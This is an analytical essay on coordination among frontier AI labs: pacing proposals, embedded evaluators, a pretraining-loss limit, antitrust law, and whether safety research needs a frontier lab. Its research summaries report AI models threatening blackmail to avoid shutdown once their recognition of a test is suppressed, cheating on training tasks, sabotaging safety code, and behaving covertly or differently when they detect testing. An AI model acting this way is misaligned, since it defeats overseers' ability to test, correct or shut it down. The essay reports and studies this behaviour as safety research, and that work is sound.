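*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match the embedded evaluators. OpenAI had its own reasons to invite outsiders in after the attack on Hugging Face, but Altman's pledge was a response to a specific promise Anthropic had just made. This is the clearest case of the race to the top in the public record.

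On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, so they have accepted outside scrutiny in principle. But Gan points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop AI.

OpenAI had meanwhile paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A pause puts a lab at less of a disadvantage if its rivals pause too, so they presumably believed that the others had carried on. The visible evidence fits that belief. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet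 With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. But Google may have finished training some of them before OpenAI's pause began. Training schedules would be much better evidence, but the labs keep them private. Despite the pause, OpenAI released a new flagship in November, in the same ten days as Anthropic and Google.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next model is the clearest example of unilateral restraint so far, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur reports that it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points. The median leading model has held the lead for about seven weeks,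 so Anthropic could lose roughly as much time in the lead as a typical leading model gets.

Delaying the training of its latest model was a real sacrifice for Anthropic, though the company could afford it. It had raised $81 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November, the largest on record (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Labs have matched each other's promises of openness within hours, but no rival is known to have postponed a training run in response to Anthropic's delay, and there is no clear case yet of one lab slowing down because another did.

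### What embedded evaluators are allowed to see

A lab that slows down on condition that its rivals do the same needs someone to check on them. Amodei compares evaluators embedded in labs to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

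Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish its review. Reuters has also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could say because they feared for their trade secrets.

One of the first results was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety reason, but it also protects Anthropic's business. Competition therefore weakens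 the inspections that are supposed to make restraint possible, because a lab with close rivals has more to lose from what an inspector might reveal.

METR at least disclosed that there were redactions and described what kinds of evidence were missing. An evaluator with this access can also report things a lab would never have volunteered. Still, Mowshowitz concludes that the labs are not giving the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide.

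The labs also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) admits that there are no set standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's own criteria say evaluators should be financially independent of the company they evaluate. A commercial partner with that much invested will find this harder than a nonprofit that takes no money from labs. New York's garages passed more polluting cars when customers could go elsewhere, and evaluators may be similarly tempted to go easy on labs that can replace them.

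### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

Even a perfect inspector needs something to measure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested the loss that a model reaches in pretraining. In this first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is

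L = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ],

where n is the number of tokens in a test text and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is e^L. A lower loss means better predictions.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on the company's own computer code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Pachocki argues that important new abilities came with these numerically small improvements, and that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50 percent.

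He proposes that labs agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone would be a successor to reading the reasoning that models write out before answering, which is one way labs monitor them now. Once they reached the milestone, labs would agree on the next limit.

A first limit could start to matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. At the recent rate, a lab would take five or six months to get from a loss of 0.76 to the range that worries Pachocki, compared with about three years at the old rate. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research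 and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation.

The measure has two practical advantages. Developers track the loss during training, so a lab could stop a run as it approached the limit. The loss also reflects both better training methods and more chips, whereas a cap on computing power would not account for better methods. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers the measure to a compute limit for that reason, but is not convinced it is the right metric.

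The biggest gap in a limit on loss is that it doesn't cover what happens after pretraining. Pachocki himself says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, reasoning models transformed the field while OpenAI's loss figures hardly moved. A limit on loss alone would have missed much of that change, and labs that had reached the limit could keep racing by putting their resources into later training. Pachocki therefore wants other measurements used alongside it. The loss also can't be used to predict whether a model will follow instructions or try to evade control.

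Comparing labs is also difficult, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same passage, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct for this, but not for differences in training data. A model trained on code resembling OpenAI's will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable model that wasn't.

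Labs normally want a low loss, but a limit would also give them a reason to make their models look worse than they are, for instance by leaving out training data that resembled the test. An outside body would have to keep the test text secret and vary it. Some text is impossible to predict, so the loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki warns that near that floor, smaller improvements in loss would mean larger gains in ability, so lowering the limit in equal steps would permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

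Amodei of Anthropic has instead proposed a law that would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI, he suggests no values for the thresholds and would let a qualified government agency set them. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can be used to develop its successors, except in safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already applies such a rule to itself, but for only 14 days. The difference suggests how much longer Amodei thinks the company could wait if its rivals had to do the same.

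Anthropic and OpenAI are closer in their positions than their rivalry suggests. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI called for proof of adequate safeguards before AI advances past each successive capability threshold. It also said that AI should not become too much more intelligent than people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The labs still have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI has published some of its internal pretraining metrics, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable data from other labs. If a careful example were enough to move competitors, Anthropic should be among the first to respond with its own figures.

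### Whether more labs make agreement harder

Events in 2026 only weakly support the idea that the number of parties prevents agreement. Six companies signed the White House accord within weeks, yet OpenAI and Anthropic could not complete a contract to test each other's models. The accord required much less of its members, since it carries no penalties. So far, how much an agreement requires has mattered more than how many members it has. Numbers may matter more for a limit on speed, which no group of labs has yet tried to negotiate in detail. By October Altman was presenting three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

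Each additional lab makes it harder to agree on a shared measure, because it has its own training data, its own way of dividing text into tokens and its own view of which measure would suit it. The other labs also can't check its compliance themselves. OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Embedded evaluators could help, but only if every lab accepts them on similar terms.

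American antitrust law is an obstacle to a pacing agreement however many labs take part. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research by having courts weigh a venture's benefits against its harms and by limiting damages if the companies notify the government. Congress wrote it for companies that want to research together, so it is poorly suited to an agreement to do less research. Miller thinks the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Stan notes that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver, a remark that the consumers suing the labs now quote against the company.

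The labs' request for antitrust protection has been poorly received. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow down together. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's version as narrow, but says lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies suspect it would strengthen the largest firms. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would stifle new competitors.

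These critics are probably right that pacing would protect the existing leaders. But if each new lab adds to the danger, keeping some labs out is partly a benefit, and the objection is then about who should decide and who should profit. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the decision shouldn't belong to Amodei, whose company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A government could address both concerns by setting the limit itself and taxing or capping what the protected companies earn from it, though none of the labs has asked for that.

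Any voluntary limit can also fail if a capable company refuses to join. Amodei proposes regulating every American frontier lab, which he considers the most effective method because it covers companies that won't cooperate. But the labs' support for binding rules is limited. In Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

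American law would not bind Chinese labs, which did not sign the accord either. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months. If a 90-day waiting period delayed each generation of American models by the full 90 days while Chinese labs continued at their present speed, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations and a 12-month lead after four. The real loss would be smaller, because American labs could work on the next model during the wait and Chinese labs would have less to copy. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. These could lengthen the lead, but they may make Chinese leaders less willing to agree to a limit of their own.

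## Whether safety research needs a lab with its own frontier models

Anthropic's founders wanted a frontier lab partly so that safety researchers would have frontier models to study. The strength of that reason depends on what researchers need to do with a model and how new the model has to be.

### What researchers need from a model

A paying customer can send text to a model and read its answers. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also read and change its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Whoever controls training can choose the data, decide which behaviour to reward, and compare copies of the model saved at different stages. Safety research differs in how much of this it requires:

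- Checking a new model's internals before release takes the weights of that particular model.
- Finding out how a training method causes or prevents bad behaviour takes control of training, though a small model will often do.
- Testing how a commercial model behaves takes only paid access, or access that the company grants to outsiders.
- Developing a new method can often start on older models or open-weight ones.

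Some useful safety research needs no model. For example, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is attempting sabotage.

Only pre-release checks strictly require the newest model, and they become necessary because somebody has built it. They give every frontier lab a reason to employ safety researchers or give outside researchers access, but they can't justify founding another lab, because that lab would be creating the model that needs checking.

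### Six results and who could have produced them

The table lists six prominent safety results from 2025 and 2026.

| Result | Who did it | Models | Access used | Could outsiders do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code makes a model malicious in general (February 2025) | Mostly independent and academic researchers | GPT-4o and open models | Paid fine-tuning, open weights | They did |
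| Filtering training data keeps a model ignorant of biological weapons (August 2025) | A nonprofit, a government institute and academics | New small models | Full control of training | They did |
| Training reduces covert misbehaviour (September 2025) | OpenAI and Apollo Research | o3 and o4-mini | Control of training, hidden reasoning | Not on these models |
| Learning to cheat leads to sabotage (November 2025) | Anthropic | An internal model | The company's own training tasks | Only with substitute tasks |
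| Researchers read a model's unspoken concepts (July 2026) | Anthropic | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Weights | Yes, on open models |
| AI agents find fixes for safety failures (August 2026) | Anthropic and visiting researchers | Open models and an unreleased Claude | Mostly paid access and open weights | Most of it |

The result on insecure code is the best evidence that safety research doesn't need a frontier lab. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then answered a set of unrelated questions maliciously about 20 percent of the time. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let customers train a model further without seeing its weights. Other researchers soon reproduced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters.

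Outsiders can also control a whole training run if the model is small. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford academics to train models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out texts that would help someone make biological weapons. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. The experiment couldn't show whether a far larger model would work out the missing knowledge for itself.

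Anthropic's work on unspoken concepts needed weights. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a technique called the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. For each layer of the model, they measured how a small change in the activations h would change the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts to get a matrix J. The reading at any moment is

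softmax(W · norm(J·h)),

where W is the model's own table for converting its final layer into a score for each word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top words name concepts that the model is disposed to mention, whether or not it ever does. When researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

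Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes using the lens in a staged safety test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A customer who sees only text can't suppress a model's recognition of a test in this way, so the experiment is a strong argument for giving evaluators the weights.

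*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is a weaker argument for being at the frontier. Anthropic published it nine months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, which the open-weight Kimi K2.5 had slightly overtaken in January by Epoch AI's scores. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He writes in the external commentary on the paper (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that the lens seems to work well with only ten short texts, so it needs little compute. He doubts some of the finer details and whether they hold for other models.

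Anthropic released the code for the method, and academics were using it within months. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) applied the method to four open-weight models, the largest with 284 billion parameters. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also uses it.

Outsiders could therefore have discovered the lens, although none did. A well-funded team with years of experience probably mattered more than an unusually capable model. An independent blogger had introduced a simpler forerunner, the logit lens, in 2020 using the much smaller GPT-2. Anthropic's lead may still have benefited its rivals, since Nanda wants to use the new lens to audit Google's Gemini models. But an outside group could have helped Google just as much by publishing the same method.

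Outsiders can also do most of the research on automated alignment researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to each of ten problems, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour applying it to a small open model on one processor, saw the score and tried again. For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

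Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 per problem, plus processor rental. A university could afford that, and the code is public. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already released a similar tool in March (*A3*, 2026). Chen was a visiting fellow at Anthropic, and Wen works at UC Berkeley.

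One of the experiments did need a lab. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early copy of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the copy scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agents had been improving its score on the same kind of audit, so the result may overstate how well aligned it became. Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on an unreleased Claude, but Chen and colleagues ran a comparable week-long search on an open model with 72 billion parameters.

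The strongest evidence for needing a lab comes from research on how frontier models behave during training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, trained o3 to reason about rules against covert misbehaviour, and the share of tests in which it misbehaved covertly fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may account for part of the improvement. Researchers could discover this only because OpenAI let Apollo read the model's normally hidden reasoning.

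Anthropic's study of cheating used programming tasks from its own production training. A model that learned to cheat on these tasks also began to deceive people, and it sabotaged code meant for safety research in about 12 percent of trials. Outsiders can build substitute tasks, but they can't show that the danger arises in a company's real training tasks. The remedy depended much less on a lab. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that a model doesn't learn to cheat from examples of cheating if the training prompts explicitly ask it to cheat. Researchers developed this method on small open models, and another group independently developed a similar one.

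### How long outsiders wait

Outsiders who need weights have to wait for an open model as capable as the closed one. In May, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months, which is a reasonable first estimate of the wait. Kimi K2.5 came out 120 days after Sonnet 4.5.

Other estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ. Epoch AI earlier estimated three months. Using another index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The longer cyber lag matters for research on loss of control because an AI system trying to escape its developer would probably need those skills. Open models also tend to do relatively worse on tests with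 secret questions, so the general figure may be too low.

These estimates count from a closed model's release, but its developers have it earlier. If a lab's own researchers have studied a model for three months by then, outsiders who rely on open models start seven months behind them, or nine to ten months behind for cyber skills. The open model has also been trained differently and may not share the closed model's faults. A finding about how language models represent concepts may well apply to both, but researchers can't find a hidden goal that exists only in Claude or GPT by studying an open model.

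The wait takes up a larger share of the time available for study as progress speeds up. Suppose signs of a danger first appear 24 months before a model in which it could be catastrophic. Outsiders who wait four months still have 20 months to study it. If progress becomes four times as fast, the period shrinks to six months, so a four-month wait leaves them two months and a six-month wait leaves them none.

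The lag might shrink too if developers of open models use AI to speed up their work, or grow if the leading labs keep their best models for internal research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already help develop their successors. Faster progress therefore strengthens the case for giving researchers early access. It also strengthens the case against pushing the frontier, because a lab that does so leaves less time for researchers elsewhere, who produced or reproduced half of the six results above.

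### Having a model, selling it and leading with it

A company can train a model for research without selling it, as Anthropic did with the first Claude in 2022. Selling a model brings in money and gives researchers some information they can't get otherwise. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool to attack about 30 organisations. As the seller, Anthropic alone could observe that misuse directly, but the attackers could not have used the tool if Anthropic hadn't sold it.

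Safety research gains less from having the leading model than from having a frontier model at all. The typical leading model stays in front for about seven weeks, so the lab that built it can study a new level of capability about seven weeks before the next lab does. That head start could matter in an emergency, but it is a small benefit to weigh against the effect of pushing other labs to move faster.

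Anthropic's own history also suggests that it could do good research without having the leading model. While its models trailed GPT-4, it published a method for separating a model's activations into understandable features, which it first demonstrated on a tiny one-layer model. In January 2024, still before Claude 3 took the lead, it showed that standard safety training can fail to remove deceptive behaviour that researchers have deliberately planted. A company that far behind might have struggled to keep raising money, though, so taking the lead may have helped its research indirectly.

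### How much of the money goes to safety

Revenue is probably the best argument for a commercial lab, because even a small share of a frontier lab's revenue can pay for more safety research than the main independent funders do. One percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion would be $810 million. The UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million in 2025, and Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest charitable funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research that year.

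Labs rarely publish what share of their staff or computing power they devote to safety research. OpenAI made the clearest promise in July 2023, when it promised a new team working on the control of superintelligence 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. In May 2024 the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. Leike then joined Anthropic, which gave him an interest in how the two labs compare, but he made his complaint before he moved.

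Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 additional employees to safety projects is a real commitment, but calculating the share of staff who work on safety would also require the total numbers of safety and capability staff. Gan's model allots 5 percent of computing power to safety, a figure that is assumed rather than measured. Classifying staff as safety or capability would be difficult even with full records, because making a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and the product.

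Training from human feedback is the best-known example of safety research that also advanced AI capabilities. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, developed it in 2017 partly to make AI systems follow human wishes. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success. A lab that counts such work as safety research should also consider how much it sped up the race.

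The 2026 results overlap less directly with capability research. Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that significantly reduced a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but they didn't try to raise those scores. However, an agent that searches for training methods to improve a safety score could also search for ones that improve a programming score. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because researchers get feedback on capability more easily. The Jacobian lens seems safer to share, since it mostly shows what a model is representing, though that might also help developers build models that reason better.

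### Ways to study frontier models without owning one

Outside researchers can work inside an existing lab. METR's evaluators at Anthropic already have much of the access such researchers would need, but their task is to assess risk, and they can't see the models' architecture. Embedded researchers would also need computing power, some control over training and the right to publish. Visiting fellows at Anthropic have done useful experiments, including on an unreleased model, but the lab chooses the fellows. A law could guarantee outside researchers places at every frontier lab, including labs that would never invite them.

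Some safety research can be done from outside a frontier lab. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests they had run on each other's models through their ordinary paid services, with some safeguards switched off. Any competent outsider could do the same with the companies' permission.

Unlike a visiting team, a government institute can work with several labs and doesn't depend on any of them for income. The UK institute has tested models before release, but under voluntary agreements. It could do more if labs had to give it copies of their weights, although each copy would be another target for thieves. A public body could also train its own frontier model. That would give it full control but add another place where a disaster could start, even if it sold nothing and never tried to lead.

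Training models one generation behind the frontier would be much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, about an eleventh of the roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after it. Its developers benefited from seeing what had already worked elsewhere.

A lab that deliberately stayed six months behind would have models no more capable than those anyone could download. It would gain control of training and a full record of how each model developed, but outsiders can already get much of that record for smaller models, because the nonprofit Ai2 publishes the data and intermediate copies of its Olmo models. Customers could use a free model of the same quality, so the lab would have trouble covering its costs and would probably need public or charitable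 money. But it would put little pressure on the leaders, much like the newcomer in Armstrong's model that stays behind the top two and adds no risk.

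## What experts and insiders say, and who stands to gain

People who build or study AI know things that are missing from theoretical models and public records, such as how a lab behaves as a deadline approaches. Many also own shares in a lab, work for one, or raise money by warning about labs. Their testimony is most useful when it is specific and they stand to lose something by giving it.

### What surveys ask about the race

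Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states race to develop AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5.

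The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were (confidence interval 12 to 21.6 percent). With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 7 percent, while the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons fell only to 12 percent. The experts may think a race is easier to control than the technology itself. But each of them had to imagine what the precautions would be, and Saeri and colleagues say their study design can't show why some estimates fell further than others.

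The survey counted as a catastrophe, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not estimates of extinction. Nvidia alone lost almost $600 billion of market value on one day in January 2025, when DeepSeek's success alarmed investors. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. The survey is not fully independent of the formal models. Many of its contributing authors took part as experts, and those authors include Han, who worked on both the imitation model and the online race experiment.

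Surveys that ask about extinction rarely mention competition. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent. The typical answer was 10 percent when the question specified loss of control. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent from 1,489 respondents. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and those who worry most may have been more likely to reply.

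*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could want that because of the race, or because they think the technology would be dangerous even with a single developer.

None of these results shows how experts think the risk depends on the number of labs. A survey could find out by asking each expert for the probability of extinction with the current labs and with one of them removed.

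The best-known evidence of lab employees' views is a petition, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. A copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), had 1,134 names on 28 July, 267 of them withheld from the public. A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives. The petition shows that many insiders want a common rule to be possible, but it can't show what share of all employees want this, because petitions attract people who already agree with them.

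### People who left

Jacob Coxon spent three years on the first stage of training large models, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan reports that Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race to be first.

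Coxon's evidence is less damning than his conclusion. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports an interview in which he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. His account confirms that competition shapes how people at Anthropic think, but not that it has weakened any safeguard, though four months is a short time in which to see that happen.

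Mrinank Sharma, who joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complains that the letter contained no specifics. Sharma's position makes him a better-placed witness than Coxon, but outsiders don't know what the pressures were or what anyone set aside, so they can't tell whether rival labs contributed to those pressures.

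Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do research on training models to use computers, and rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He left in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. Zarkesh says his doubts grew after he left, during hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, safety researchers and journalists. He found that rivals shared more of Anthropic's concerns than he had believed. He can speak with authority about how Anthropic's staff saw their competitors, but he also claims that the company accelerated OpenAI and Google, and he had no inside view of decisions there.

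Some former lab employees disagree about what one lab could do alone. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. According to SMARTmania, he thinks companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. In Irving's view, each company is more responsible for continuing, while Ladish's view puts more of the burden on governments.

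### People who joined or stayed

Evan Hubinger remains at Anthropic although he thinks AI is more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone within a decade. He endorsed Coxon's description of what people in the company believe. Nolan reports that he also said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Hubinger led Anthropic's experiment on planted deceptive behaviour, the kind of work safety researchers join a lab to do. Anthropic published the result even though it reflected badly on the safety training the whole industry used.

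Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that more senior employees are more concerned. Senior employees usually own more equity, so if he is right, their financial stake has not stopped them from seeing the danger, though it may still affect what they think they should do about it.

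Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance that AI leads to extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. That is a sensible way for an employee to decide whether to stay, but it doesn't settle whether the lab should exist, because a researcher can lower the risk at a lab that has raised it overall.

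In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published one of the fullest explanations of a decision to join a frontier lab. He was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help decide what character and values its models should have. He wrote that he put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in double digits, that Anthropic itself might play an important part in such an outcome, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined because he thought the work was important and that he could do it well there. Anyone who accepts his reasoning could work at an existing lab and still oppose the founding of another.

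Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He said at the time that there was a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Ghaffary also quotes him as saying that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. As a board member, he can press an existing company to be more careful without creating a new one.

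Those who stay can also apply pressure that outsiders can't. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that after Coxon's resignation some employees urged top executives to pause development until safeguards caught up. One Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". At OpenAI, Sam Altman told staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He may have decided this for reasons other than staff pressure, but employees a lab can't easily replace have some power over it.

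The careers of such people suggest one benefit of having several labs. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and continued similar work at Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025, and wrote that he had disagreed with Google's leaders about publishing security research. If there were only one frontier lab, they would have had to accept its terms or stop working on frontier models. When there are more labs, researchers can more credibly threaten to leave, which may improve conditions for safety work everywhere. But a second or third lab that treats such work well is enough to provide this benefit, and a fourth or fifth would add much less.

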